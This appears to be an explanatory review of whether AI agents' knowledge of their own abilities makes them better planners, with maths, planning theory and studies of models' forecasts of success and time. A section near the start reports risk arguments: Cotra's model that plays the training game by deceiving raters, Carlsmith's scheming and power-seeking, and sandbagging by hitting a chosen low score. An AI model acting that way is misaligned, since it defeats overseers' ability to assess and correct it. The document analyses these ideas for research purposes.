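# Does knowing its own abilities make an AI agent a better planner?

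## The proposed link between self-knowledge and planning

AI agents are programs that work through tasks in many steps, such as reading files, running code and calling other software, and adjust to the results. Most are now built around a large language model. Developers want agents that can pursue goals taking hours or days, which requires planning. A plan assumes that the agent can carry out each step in roughly the time allowed. *Capability self-knowledge* is an agent's ability to predict which tasks it will succeed at and how much time and other resources they will take. An agent with more of it would plausibly plan better, and improving either ability might also improve the other.

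Suppose a software team gives a coding agent ten bugs to fix and enough computing time for about five. The agent can fix five of the ten, but nobody has told it which. If it works from the top of the list and can't fix the first three, it may spend most of its computing time on code that never passes the tests. An agent that could identify the five bugs it can fix would fix all five.

*TRIAGE* (Al Nazi and Roy Dipta, 2026) describes a test in which a language model receives a pool of problems with point values and a budget of tokens, the word fragments that models produce and the usual unit for their effort. Before attempting any problem, the model must commit to one ordered plan that fixes which problems it will try and how many tokens each will get. The paper divides this task into four judgements: feasibility, cost, selection and sequencing. The first two draw on the model's knowledge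 of its own abilities, and the last two are planning. Selecting well requires some view of feasibility and cost, so the link between self-knowledge and planning looks almost trivially true in this setting.

The benefit of self-knowledge for planning is less obvious in other cases. When a failed attempt takes a few seconds and the failure is easy to detect, an agent can try all ten repairs and keep what works.

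### Where the question comes from

Much of the interest in the link comes from arguments about AI risk. According to some of these arguments, certain dangerous dispositions appear only in a system that has both long-horizon agency and *situational awareness*, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. A model's knowledge of its own abilities is one part of situational awareness. If these arguments are right, the risk depends partly on whether situational awareness and long-horizon agency develop together.

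In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Cotra imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex with human feedback on a very wide range of hard tasks. The training makes Alex good at creative plans for long-term, open-ended goals. Alex also comes to understand that it is a machine learning model, how its training works, and how the people who rate its output think. Those people make systematic mistakes, so deceptive behaviour sometimes gets a higher rating than honest behaviour would. A planner that understands this can "play the training game" by appearing safe at all times and exploiting the raters' errors when doing so improves its ratings. This strategy requires both abilities, because a planner that knew nothing about its training process could not target the raters' errors, and a model that understood its situation but could not plan would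 have little use for that knowledge.

Cotra assumes that the model can plan, because Magma wants a planner and the training method produces one. Situational awareness is then a likely consequence, because such broad training is full of information about the model's own situation. This is a guess about timing, that training strong enough to produce the planner will probably produce the awareness too. Cotra makes it about a deliberately simplified scenario in which companies race ahead and take only basic safety measures.

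The systems that worry Carlsmith (2021) in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* meet three conditions. They have advanced capabilities, they plan, and they have "strategic awareness", meaning that the models they plan with represent with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, plans but lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game, so a narrow system can plan without it. It is less clear that a system could plan across the whole of software engineering or business without such awareness, because it may need to take facts about itself and its overseers into account.

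The order in which situational awareness and long-term goals arise matters most in Carlsmith's later work on *scheming*, which means performing well in training as a way of gaining power afterwards. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) lists three requirements: situational awareness, goals that reach beyond the current training episode, and a strategy of earning reward now in order to have power later. Carlsmith points out that before a model has situational awareness, training actively penalises goals that reach beyond the episode whenever they lead the model to give up reward. Once the model understands its training, it can pursue the same goals by scoring well, so training no longer penalises them. A developer who could tell when awareness appears, and delay it, would have longer to train against those goals. The delay would help, but Carlsmith also notes that a model with no plans beyond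 the current episode may still fake good behaviour to collect reward.

"Arrival" is also imprecise, because what it describes comes in degrees. In a more recent essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith judges that existing agents already meet many of the conditions on agency and motivation.

None of this yet gives self-assessment a special role. Cotra's and Carlsmith's arguments rely mainly on a model's understanding of its training and its overseers, which is very different from knowing which bugs it can fix. Capability self-knowledge becomes relevant when the model has to judge whether a risky action would succeed. Carlsmith's recent essay treats the chance of success as one factor in whether going rogue is rational for an AI. Carlsmith's earlier *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* assumes that the AI's view of its chances is "at least decently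 well-calibrated".

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, give more concrete examples. If somebody instructs an agent to carry out a cyberattack, one failed action may expose it, so an agent that can foresee its failures is more dangerous. Self-knowledge also helps a model with *sandbagging*, which means deliberately scoring below its true ability on a test. To hit a chosen score, the model must know which questions it would otherwise get right. An overconfident model will deliberately get too many questions wrong and score below the target.

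### Capability self-knowledge and other kinds

Cotra defines situational awareness as a cluster of skills that includes making predictions about oneself. Existing tests cover these skills unevenly. The Situational Awareness Dataset has seven categories of task and, according to *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025), more than 13,000 questions. It tests whether models know facts about themselves and their deployment and, according to *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025), whether they recognise text they wrote. The survey *AI Awareness* (2025) treats the ability to tell training, evaluation and deployment apart as a distinct facet of situational awareness.

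A model could do well on general tests of situational awareness without knowing which of the ten bugs it can repair. It can learn its name and its maker from training text or its operator's instructions, but neither fact affects whether it can fix a particular piece of code. Conversely, an agent with a good log of its past repairs, sorted by type of bug, might forecast its results very well without knowing who built it. High scores on such tests are therefore weak evidence of capability self-knowledge.

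*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) reports that a model's difficulty estimates predict other models' performance about as well as they predict its own. A forecast might therefore reflect a general sense of which tasks are hard, with little insight into the particular model. This may hardly matter for choosing among the ten repairs, because an accurate forecast is useful whatever its source. It would matter on tasks where an agent's strengths differ from those of other agents, because a general sense of difficulty would predict its performance poorly.

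### Planning, monitoring and control

*Planning* means choosing and ordering actions or subgoals in advance to reach a distant goal. A *subgoal* is an intermediate state or task that the agent aims for on the way. Carlsmith's 2021 report similarly describes a planner as a system that uses a model of the world, including what its actions would cause, to select the actions that best meet its objectives. On this definition, a language model that writes an excellent business plan on request is not planning unless it uses the plan to select its own outputs or actions. The plan may concern the system's own effort rather than the outside world, so the agent with ten repairs and a limited budget can count as a planner.

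The terms for self-assessment come from psychology. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divided thinking into an object level, which does the work, and a meta-level, which holds a model of the object level. *Monitoring* gives the meta-level information about how the work is going or is likely to go. *Control* is the meta-level starting an action, letting it continue or stopping it. An AI agent exercises control when a judgement about its own work leads it to attempt a task, decline it, retry, give up or spend more effort.

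Nelson and Narens use the running example of a student preparing for an exam. The student decides how thoroughly to learn each item, judges in advance how hard each will be, and divides up the hours accordingly, so planning depends on monitoring from the start. In earlier experiments, Nelson and a colleague had found that people do spend longer on items they expect to be harder. But monitoring and control did not guarantee a good result. In the same experiments, students told to keep studying each item until they were sure of perfect recall later remembered 49 per cent of the items. They may have misjudged what they had learned, or they may have got tired of studying; Nelson and Narens call for more work on motivation.

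A system can also have monitoring without control, or control without monitoring. Nelson and Narens sketch a "spylike" arrangement in which the meta-level receives information about the system but cannot act on it. Similarly, a coding agent might accurately list the bugs it cannot fix and then start on the first one anyway, and it would still get a perfect score on a test that only collects its forecasts. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), a benchmark that applies the scheme to language models, adds the reverse case, in which a system follows the same policy whether or not its answers are right. A coding agent that spends twenty minutes on every bug would be an example.

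### Calibration and discrimination

The forecasts can be good in one respect and useless in another. Suppose that, before starting, the agent states the probability that it will succeed at each repair, called an *in-advance estimate*. It would solve five of the ten.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and actual success rates. If the agent gives 90 per cent for every repair and only half succeed, its *overconfidence*, the average prediction minus the success rate, is 40 percentage points. *Discrimination* is the ability to give higher estimates to tasks that will succeed than to tasks that will fail. The usual measure is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. If five repairs succeed and five fail, there are 25 pairs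 to compare. The agent gave every repair the same estimate, so all 25 are ties and its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

If the agent instead gives 95 per cent for the five repairs it would solve and 85 per cent for the five it would fail, its average confidence is still 90 per cent and its overconfidence is still 40 points. But it now orders all 25 pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 1, and a cut-off at 90 per cent selects only the five repairs it would solve. The table adds two more cases and assumes there is time for any five repairs.

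| In-advance estimates | Overconfidence | AUROC | Repairs finished if the agent takes its five highest-rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all ten | 40 points | 0.5 | 2.5 on average |
| 50% for all ten | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 on average |
| 95% for four solved and one failed, 85% for the rest | 40 points | 0.8 | 4 |
| 95% for the solved, 85% for the failed | 40 points | 1 | 5 |

If an agent succeeds at half its tasks and predicts a 50 per cent chance of success for every one, it estimates its overall success rate correctly but chooses between tasks no better than chance. When it only has to pick five tasks to attempt, the quality of its choice depends only on how well its predictions rank the tasks.

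Calibration starts to matter when failure has a price. Say that each successful repair earns a point and each failed one loses a point, with no limit on time. An agent should then attempt whatever it has a better than even chance of fixing. With estimates of 95 and 85 per cent it attempts all ten and ends on zero, as if it had stayed idle, although its ranking is perfect. Someone who had seen its past results could rescue it by moving the cut-off up to 90. No cut-off can rescue the agent that gives 90 per cent throughout, because its estimates contain nothing to separate one repair from another. This is a reason to look at discrimination first when judging whether an agent's self-knowledge could improve its plans, and to treat plain overconfidence as the more repairable fault. (The language models that Barkan and colleagues tested were all overconfident, and most discriminated better than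 chance.)

### Two claims about the link

The claim that self-knowledge and planning are linked can mean at least two things. *Functional coupling* means that an agent that knows its own abilities better plans better, other things equal. One could test this by improving an agent's estimates of its abilities, leaving its other skills unchanged, and checking whether its plans improve. *Developmental coupling* means that training or progress in either self-knowledge or planning improves the other. Testing it requires training one and measuring the other before and after.

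Functional coupling can hold without developmental coupling. If the software team trains its agent by rewarding it for each finished repair, the reward will rise when the agent gets better at predicting which bugs it can fix. But the reward will also rise if the agent gets better at fixing bugs or learns to drop any bug after twenty minutes, and neither requires better predictions. So training may not produce accurate estimates, even though they would help the agent. Conversely, an agent that practices forecasting could make more accurate estimates but still ignore them when it plans, like the spy in Nelson and Narens's scheme.

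The estimates can come from outside the agent. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta describe scheduling systems in which a predictor separate from the language model estimates how long each request will take and sets the order. A team could give its coding agent forecasts of success from a similar predictor. If the agent planned better as a result, that would show that such forecasts are useful to a planner, which is most of the functional coupling claim, but the agent's self-knowledge would not have changed.

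Planning and self-knowledge both improve from one generation of models to the next, but this does not show that either contributes to the other. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) place planning and self-monitoring in separate faculties of a ten-part scheme of cognitive abilities, while stressing that the faculties interact and build on one another. Larger models and broader training could improve both faculties at once even if neither used the other. That would be enough for Cotra's risk argument, which requires planning and awareness to come out of the same training run but does not require one to have caused the other.

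## Why a plan depends on what the planner can do

The smallest plan an agent can make is a decision to accept or decline one task. Even this decision shows when functional coupling should and should not hold.

### Accepting or declining a task

Suppose an agent receives a stream of offers and can do a share *f* of them. It accepts a share TPR (the true positive rate) of the tasks it can do, and a share FPR (the false positive rate) of the tasks it can't. A success earns R, a failure costs C, and declining earns nothing. The chance that an offer is a task the agent can do and accepts is f·TPR. The chance that it is a task the agent can't do but accepts anyway is (1 − f)·FPR. So:

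Expected profit per offer = f·TPR·R − (1 − f)·FPR·C

Two rates describe how well an agent knows its own abilities. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of tasks it can do that it accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of tasks it can't do that it accepts. An agent with no self-knowledge accepts both kinds of task equally often, while one with perfect self-knowledge has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0.

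Suppose the agent can do half the tasks, R and C are both 1, and it accepts 70 per cent of the tasks it can do and 40 per cent of those it can't. It earns 0.5 × 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.15 per offer. It would earn 0 if it accepted everything, and 0.5 if it knew its abilities perfectly. This agent is a mediocre judge of itself (its AUROC would be 0.65 if it could only answer yes or no), but it still earns more by using its judgement than by accepting everything.

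Suppose the same agent gets easier work and can do 90 per cent of the tasks. With the same selectivity it earns 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.59, but accepting everything would earn 0.80. It declines 33 of every 100 offers, including 27 it could have done. At these stakes it should also accept the tasks it doubts it can do, but to work this out it would need to know how often its doubts are right. That is a matter of calibration, since its discrimination has not changed.

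With equal stakes and these acceptance rates, the agent does better than both accepting everything and declining everything only if it can do between about 36 and 67 per cent of the tasks. Perfect self-knowledge always helps, and its advantage over the better of those two policies is the smaller of f·R and (1 − f)·C. With stakes of 1, that is 0.5 per offer when the agent can do half the tasks and 0.1 when it can do nine-tenths of them. Barkan and colleagues offered language models paid coding tasks with equal stakes and a 50 per cent success rate, the conditions under which self-knowledge helps most. If an agent gets better at its work while the stakes stay the same, knowing its limits will eventually help it less. A higher cost of failure restores the benefit, as the third row of the table shows.

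| Tasks the agent can do | Reward for success | Cost of failure | Profit if it accepts everything | Profit if it accepts 70% of doable and 40% of undoable tasks | Profit with perfect self-knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| 90% | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

In the last row, failure costs nothing, so profit is f·TPR·R and the agent does best by accepting everything, however little it knows about itself. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) similarly proves that when a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", declining is never the model's best response, whatever it believes about the answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that the paper examined grade this way, including SWE-bench, in which models repair real software. An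 agent gains nothing on SWE-bench by recognising a repair it will get wrong. The paper proposes deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake (nine points when t is 0.9) and telling the model so in the instructions, which makes answering worthwhile only when the model's confidence is above t.

Failure usually has a downside for an agent with a limited budget, because a failed attempt uses up time. The scoring rule in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) fits this case. It subtracts τ for every answer and adds 1 for a correct one, so a model with probability p of being right gains p − τ on average by answering. If a finished repair is worth 1 and an attempt uses computing time worth 0.1, the coding agent should try any bug it has more than a 10 per cent chance of fixing. It then only needs to recognise the bugs it has little chance of fixing. According to the paper, such a rule gives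 the model a reason to act on p but does not ensure that it knows p.

### Chaining skills

When tasks are offered separately, one task has no effect on the next. In a plan, each step starts wherever the previous one ended, so the agent must know whether it can do each step from that point, not just whether it can do it in general. Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018), in *From Skills to Symbols*, worked out what a planner must know about its skills to tell whether a sequence of them will work.

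The paper's main example is a robot that has to fetch a key and open a lock. The robot's cameras and joints produce a huge stream of numbers, and planning directly with those numbers is impractical. But if the robot already has reliable skills for approaching the key, picking it up, approaching the lock and opening it, four yes-or-no facts are enough for planning: whether the robot is near the key, whether it holds the key, whether it is next to the lock, and whether the lock is open. The paper calls such facts symbols, and its subject is which symbols a given robot should have.

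In the paper, each skill has a set of states in which it can start. The robot is certain to be able to use the first skill in a plan only if every state it might be in now is in that skill's starting set. Every state in which the first skill might leave the robot must then be in the next skill's starting set, and so on to the end of the plan. For example, a plan to reach for a bottle and then grasp it is not certain to work if the reach sometimes stops short of the bottle.

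A plan passes this test if and only if the robot is certain to be able to carry out every step, so any other correct test must express the same conditions. To check any plan, a planner therefore needs only to be able to represent where each skill can start and compute where it will end.

Which facts a plan needs to include depends on what the planner can do. For example, two delivery robots might work in the same building, where one can open any door and the other can only push through doors left ajar. Only the second robot needs to keep track of which doors are ajar.

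Mistakes about skills can also make a planner reject good plans. Konidaris and colleagues tried the method in a simulated playroom, where an agent with 20 skills perceives 33 continuous quantities, mostly distances. With conditions written by hand, a standard planner found a 13-step plan in under three milliseconds. The agent then learned the conditions from thousands of examples. Its reaching skill leaves the hand at exactly the distance from which it can press a button. If the agent's estimate of either distance is slightly off, the planner may wrongly rule out reaching for the button and then pressing it.

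The paper therefore adds a probabilistic version that accounts for the agent's uncertainty about its own skills. The planner estimates the chance that each skill can start, given where the earlier skills are likely to have left the agent, and multiplies these chances together. If the agent has a 90 per cent chance of being able to start its first skill, and then an 80 per cent chance of being able to start the second, the two-step plan has a 72 per cent chance of running to the end.

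These results depend on some strong assumptions. The agent already has a fixed set of skills, and it can always tell whether a skill can start in its current state. Its goals may change but its environment does not. Plans are straight sequences, with no branches for what to do if a step fails. A compact set of symbols also requires that where a skill starts makes no difference to which skills can follow it. "Walk through the door you are facing" breaks this condition, because each door leads to a different room. Treating each door as a separate skill solves this problem.

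Language-model agents don't fit this description well. Nobody has a list of the agents' skills, a skill such as "fix this bug" works for some bugs and not for others, and an agent can change its plan halfway through. The theorem identifies information that a plan needs, but it gives no reason to think that a language model stores it in this form.

The information also goes out of date when the agent learns a new skill. Konidaris (2015) notes in *Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop* that adding a high-level skill requires a new representation. If the robot that depends on open doors learns to turn handles, a planner that still uses the old conditions will keep sending it on detours around closed doors.

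Symbols can come before skills. *Learning Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Bilevel Planning* (2022) starts from known symbols and trains skills to produce the effects that the symbols describe. *Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning* (2025) learns symbols from raw demonstrations and then uses them to learn skills. In these systems, the planner's symbols shape what the robot learns to do. But a plan still fails if the learned skills do not have the effects it relies on.

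### Allowing for one's own slips

An agent may know exactly what each action does and still plan badly, because it doesn't always take the action it intended. A standard exercise in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error on rewards, illustrates this. An agent has to cross a grid from a start square to a goal square, with a cliff between them along the bottom edge. It loses 1 point for each move and 100 for stepping off the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. The shortest path runs right along the cliff's edge.

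The agent chooses the move that looks best nine times out of ten and otherwise explores by moving in a random direction. With four directions to choose from, each move beside the edge has a 2.5 per cent chance of ending in a fall. This adds an expected loss of 2.5 points to the usual 1-point penalty for each move. Walking one row further from the edge would add only two moves to the whole trip.

Two common learning algorithms treat these slips differently. Both keep an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in square s. After each move they shift the estimate towards a target, made up of the reward r just received and the estimated value of what comes next, from the new square s′:

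- Q-learning: r + the highest Q(s′, a′) among all the actions a′ open to the agent
- SARSA: r + Q(s′, a′) for the action a′ that the agent actually takes next

Q-learning values each square as though the agent will always make the best move from then on. It correctly finds that the shortest path runs along the edge, but the agent's random moves during training keep making it fall off. SARSA's estimates include those random moves, so the squares along the edge get low values and the agent takes a longer path higher up the grid. It collects more reward during training than the Q-learning agent, even though Q-learning learned the optimal path. *On-Policy Learning* gives the example of a robot near the top of a flight of stairs, where the best route may be dangerous for a robot that is still exploring.

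The safe path is better only for an agent that slips. If the experimenter gradually reduces the random moves to zero, both algorithms settle on the path along the edge. The experimenter adds these slips on purpose and at a fixed rate. A coding agent's mistakes are less regular, but it faces a similar choice between editing a live system directly and working on a copy first. Direct editing is quicker, but whether it is wise depends on how often the agent makes a bad edit.

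The values that Q-learning finds are accurate for an agent that never slips. Suppose that the agent always chose its best move, but one time in ten the wind replaced it with a random one. Q-learning would then learn to keep away from the edge, because it accounts for randomness in the environment but not for randomness in the agent's own choices. An agent can therefore have an excellent model of the world and still make plans that suit a more reliable agent.

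Choosing the tasks with the highest estimates can also leave an agent overconfident about those tasks, even if its estimates are correct on average. Suppose the coding agent has a 50 per cent chance of completing each of its ten repairs, but it estimates 60 per cent for five of them and 40 per cent for the other five. If it picks the five with the higher estimates, it will expect to finish 60 per cent of them but on average will finish only half.

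### Does the agent have to be able to report what it knows?

The agent that learns to stay away from the cliff stores a table of values. Every value reflects the slip rate, the shape of the grid and the penalty for a fall, but the table has no separate entry for the slip rate. SARSA would learn the same values if wind caused the random moves, so the agent allows for its own slips without representing them as its own.

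The three arguments require only *implicit* self-knowledge, meaning information about the agent's abilities that affects what it does but that it may be unable to state. *Reportable* self-knowledge is information the agent can state, for instance as a probability of success. The profit formula depends only on which tasks the agent accepts. The skills-to-symbols result requires the planner to have conditions and effects for each skill, but a robot can store these without being able to describe them.

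Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) show in *General agents contain world models* that an agent's choices can reveal much of what it knows. One of their examples is a maintenance robot that can either fix a machine itself or find an engineer. If the robot is good at reaching its goals, its choice is evidence of which option is more likely to work. An observer who offers the agent many such choices can recover the probability that a given action leads to a given state, without looking inside the agent.

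The proof applies to agents that meet a standard of competence. On every goal made up of at most n subgoals in sequence, or a choice between such sequences, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. If the true probability that an action has a certain result is P, the error in the recovered value is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If an action works half the time, and an agent is at least half as likely as the best possible agent to achieve goals of up to 101 subgoals, the recovered probability is within 10 percentage points of the truth. This maximum error shrinks as the goals get longer, so an agent can't be competent over long horizons without fairly accurate knowledge of what its actions lead to. The paper also proves that no such knowledge can be recovered from an agent that is optimal only for the immediate results of its next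 action. The original proof assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that don't.

This is weaker support for a link between long-horizon planning and self-knowledge than it first appears. The robot's choice shows which option would be more likely to work for the best possible agent. An agent that is nearly that good has about the same chances, but a weaker agent's chances may be very different, as they were for the one that kept falling off the cliff. So Richens and colleagues show that a competent long-horizon planner must know a great deal about the effects of its actions, but not that it must know how reliably it will carry them out.

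Implicit knowledge is also hard to reuse. If the experimenter moves the cliff, the agent trained with SARSA has to fall again to learn where the danger is. An agent that had stored its slip rate separately, and had a map of the new grid, could work out a safe distance before its first move. Konidaris and colleagues designed their symbols for this kind of reuse, so that a robot could plan for new goals in the same environment without learning each one from scratch. *Learning Portable Representations* notes, however, that the symbols apply to the current task and do not generalise well to others. An agent that keeps meeting unfamiliar tasks probably benefits more from being able to apply its self-knowledge to new plans than from being able to put it into words.

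An agent's reports of how likely it is to succeed matter when somebody else has to use them. A software team that wants to split ten repairs between an agent and a human programmer needs the agent's forecasts in advance. Researchers also rely on reports, because asking a model for a probability is much easier than inferring one from its choices. But a test based on reports can miss implicit knowledge. An agent might give every repair a 90 per cent chance of success and still start with the ones it can fix.

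Barkan and colleagues acknowledge that a model's stated confidence may differ from whatever guides its decisions, although in their experiment a cut-off on the stated probability predicted nearly all of the models' choices to accept or decline. However, each model gave its probability and then its decision in the same reply, which may have encouraged it to make the two consistent.

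## How well models predict their own success

An agent that plans around its abilities needs to estimate them before it starts work. Most research on language models' confidence instead has the model judge an answer it has already written. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) studies both kinds of estimate. For the kind made before answering, it introduces P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, which the model predicts from the question alone.

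Kadavath and colleagues had a model answer each question many times, counted how often it was right, and trained an extra output on the network to predict its chance of answering correctly, which they called P(IK). The predictions were good on questions like those in the training set. They carried over partly to other kinds of question, but were less well calibrated. P(IK) also rose when the prompt contained a relevant source text or hints for a maths problem. This would be useful for planning, because an agent's chance of success depends on the documents and tools it has as well as on what it remembers.

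A model can contain useful information about its chances of success, which training can extract, but it may still give poor estimates when simply asked. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) asked ten small open-weight models how likely they were to get factual multiple-choice questions right. The correlation between the models' stated chances and their actual accuracy was 0.04, little better than random numbers would give.

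### Forecasts of success

Larger models do better than this. Barkan and colleagues asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate the probability that they would solve each of the 1,140 Python tasks in the BigCodeBench benchmark. Each model then attempted each task in a separate prompt. All the models were overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and seemed better at making this distinction, though most Claude models were still worse at it than several Llama and GPT models.

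People are not obviously better than language models at predicting their own success. Barkan and colleagues cite experiments by Cash and colleagues in which models predicted their own results at trivia and interpreting drawings about as accurately as people did, or better. The forecasts on the coding tasks were about as accurate as the models' forecasts in those experiments. Estimates of this quality may therefore be good enough for some useful planning.

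Reasoning models write a long hidden chain of thought before they reply, and a BigCodeBench task is short enough that a model could solve it there before predicting whether it would succeed. To prevent this, Barkan and colleagues set the reasoning budget to zero, so the newest models in the experiment, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, ran without the reasoning that people normally use them with. Reasoning would probably raise their success rates, and it might also improve their forecasts, since a model could think about what makes a task hard without finishing it. Overconfidence could therefore go up or down. Longer tasks can't be solved in the chain of thought before the forecast, and on those Barkan and colleagues found that reasoning models predicted no better than the others.

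Forecasts near the start of longer tasks can be very poor. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on four kinds of work. They recorded each agent's complete runs, then showed each model its own record up to a given turn and asked it either to give a range for the resources it still needed or to declare the task impossible. Asking after the runs kept the resources used for forecasting separate from those used for the work.

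Lin and colleagues scored the models' predictions using macro-F1, which averages how well a model identifies the runs that will succeed and how well it identifies those that will fail. A model therefore can't get a high score by always giving the same answer. In one environment, the agent manages a company's warehouse for 24 simulated weeks and must judge whether it can reach a target within its limits. Half the targets are unreachable. A model that called every target reachable would score 33.3 per cent, and one that guessed at random would average about 50. On the first turn, Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored 33.3 per cent, and the best of the five models scored 42.

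Results were similar on the software repairs in SWE-bench. Opus 4.7 succeeded in 71.9 per cent of its runs, so predicting success every time would have scored about 42 per cent, and its first-turn predictions scored 41.1 per cent. On Search-R1, where an agent must look up several facts to answer a question, three of the five models never correctly flagged a failing run at any turn, although most of their runs lasted only a few turns.

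These results are compatible with Barkan and colleagues' finding that models discriminate better than chance. An agent that expects to succeed at every task will call all of them possible, even if it gives higher probabilities to the tasks it is more likely to complete. A yes-or-no test will miss that ranking.

Not all newer models are overconfident. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes a narrow test in which six models matched three written answers to their writers' ages. Claude Fable 5 was right 94 per cent of the time but reported an average confidence of 67 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 63 per cent of the time and reported an average confidence of 64 per cent. Three other models did about as well as guessing, with roughly one correct match in three, but reported 73 to 88 per cent confidence. Anyone who chose between these models by their reported confidence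 would have preferred those three to Claude Fable 5.

This confidence comes with an answer, so it is only indirect evidence about forecasts. The grades that coding agents give their finished work are also indirect evidence, but they concern much longer tasks. In 2026, researchers tested two such agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on ProgramBench. In each task, the agent gets a working program and any documentation, but not the source code, and has to rewrite the program from scratch. After each run, the researchers asked the agent to score its work from 0 to 100 without seeing the test results.

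Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, consistently overrated its work, giving itself scores in the mid-90s for several runs that actually scored below 50. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5, usually underrated its work, typically by more than 10 per cent. It gave itself 86 for two runs that scored 99.5 and 96.7.

This contrast may mean less than it seems to, because Opus 5 scored 96.8 per cent on average and so had almost no room to overrate itself. Any doubt would show up as underrating. Both agents overrated themselves when they failed badly at rebuilding PHP, a programming language, giving themselves about 70 for work that scored 7 and 14.5. How the agents were asked may matter too. In earlier runs, the task instructions asked for a score, and both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by an average of 20 per cent. The later runs used newer models and asked in a separate message, which may have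 hinted that something was wrong with the work.

### Forecasts of time and tokens

An agent with a deadline also needs to know how long each step will take. This was the main question behind the tests of Claude Code and Codex. In the first experiment, the agent had to begin its reply by estimating how many minutes it would take to rebuild the program, and then rebuild it.

| Agent | Average prediction | Average actual time | Predictions within a factor of 1.5 | Slope |
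|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 99 minutes | 85 minutes | 64% | 0.24 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 72 minutes | 17.5 minutes | 1% | 0.19 |

The slope measures how much the predictions change with the actual times when both are on logarithmic scales. An agent whose predictions rise in proportion to the actual times has a slope of 1, and one that always makes the same guess has a slope of 0. Claude Code's slope is 0.24, so its prediction rises by only 18 per cent when the actual time doubles.

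Claude Code's time estimates look much better calibrated than Codex's mostly because of luck. Both agents tended to guess that a run would take around an hour and a half, and Claude Code's runs lasted about that long. On its runs of under 25 minutes, Claude Code overestimated by about as much as Codex did. Neither agent's guesses would help much in deciding which of two programs to rebuild first.

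The researchers then ran newer models on 235 tasks from 18 benchmarks. They removed each benchmark's usual time limits and ran a timer outside the agent's workspace. On runs that scored at least 95 per cent, Fable 5 overestimated its time by a factor of 3.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol by a factor of 9.9. An agent that overestimated by a factor of 9.9 would expect a ten-minute repair to take 99 minutes, so in two hours it would plan to do one repair when it had time for twelve.

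The overestimates were largest on short tasks, and some forecasts for long tasks were about right. On ProgramBench, the researchers gave agents just the task, then the documentation too, and then a workspace where they could try out the program. The extra information didn't improve calibration, and Sol's forecasts became longer.

Agents lack some knowledge of their own habits. In ProgramBench, Codex with Sol tended to stop after about thirty minutes, almost regardless of how complex the program was. Someone who had watched a few runs could have predicted thirty minutes every time and usually been close.

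Lin and colleagues found the opposite error for a different resource. In all 20 combinations of model and environment, their five models underestimated the resources they still needed more often than they overestimated them. The models showed the same bias when asked for a single number at the start of two kinds of task, box-pushing puzzles and Search-R1. They also gave ranges throughout their runs. In successful runs, these ranges contained the true figure about half the time at best, and hardly ever for some combinations.

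In most of these environments the resource was tokens, whereas Claude Code and Codex were predicting minutes. To turn tokens into minutes, an agent has to know how fast it writes, and the researchers who studied time found that agents tend to underestimate their speed. For example, if a repair takes 60,000 tokens and the agent writes 60 tokens a second, the repair will take about 17 minutes. If the agent expects to need only 40,000 tokens but thinks it writes 10 a second, it will predict 67 minutes, which is about four times the actual time even though its token estimate was a third too low.

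This may not be the whole explanation, because the two groups used different models and tasks, and neither compared forecasts of tokens and minutes from the same runs. But the errors could lead to different bad plans. An agent with a token limit may start more than it can finish, while an agent with a deadline may leave out work it had time for.

A clock lets an agent keep track of how much of its two hours has gone, but the agent still has to estimate how much work is left. When the researchers asked agents after a run how long they had worked, agents with a tool that returned the elapsed time were right almost every time. Agents without the tool were only a few per cent out in an ordinary session, because the logs of their work contain many timestamps. The model's estimates became much worse when the researchers gave it the record of the work outside its usual software, and removing every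 mention of time from the record doubled the errors.

### Judging one's general level

An agent facing an unfamiliar kind of task has little specific information to judge by, so it may have to rely on a general view of its own capability. Current models are often wrong about this too. In *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) asked recent Claude and OpenAI models which model they thought they were, without the operator's instructions that normally tell them. The models identified their family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but not their version or their tier within the family.

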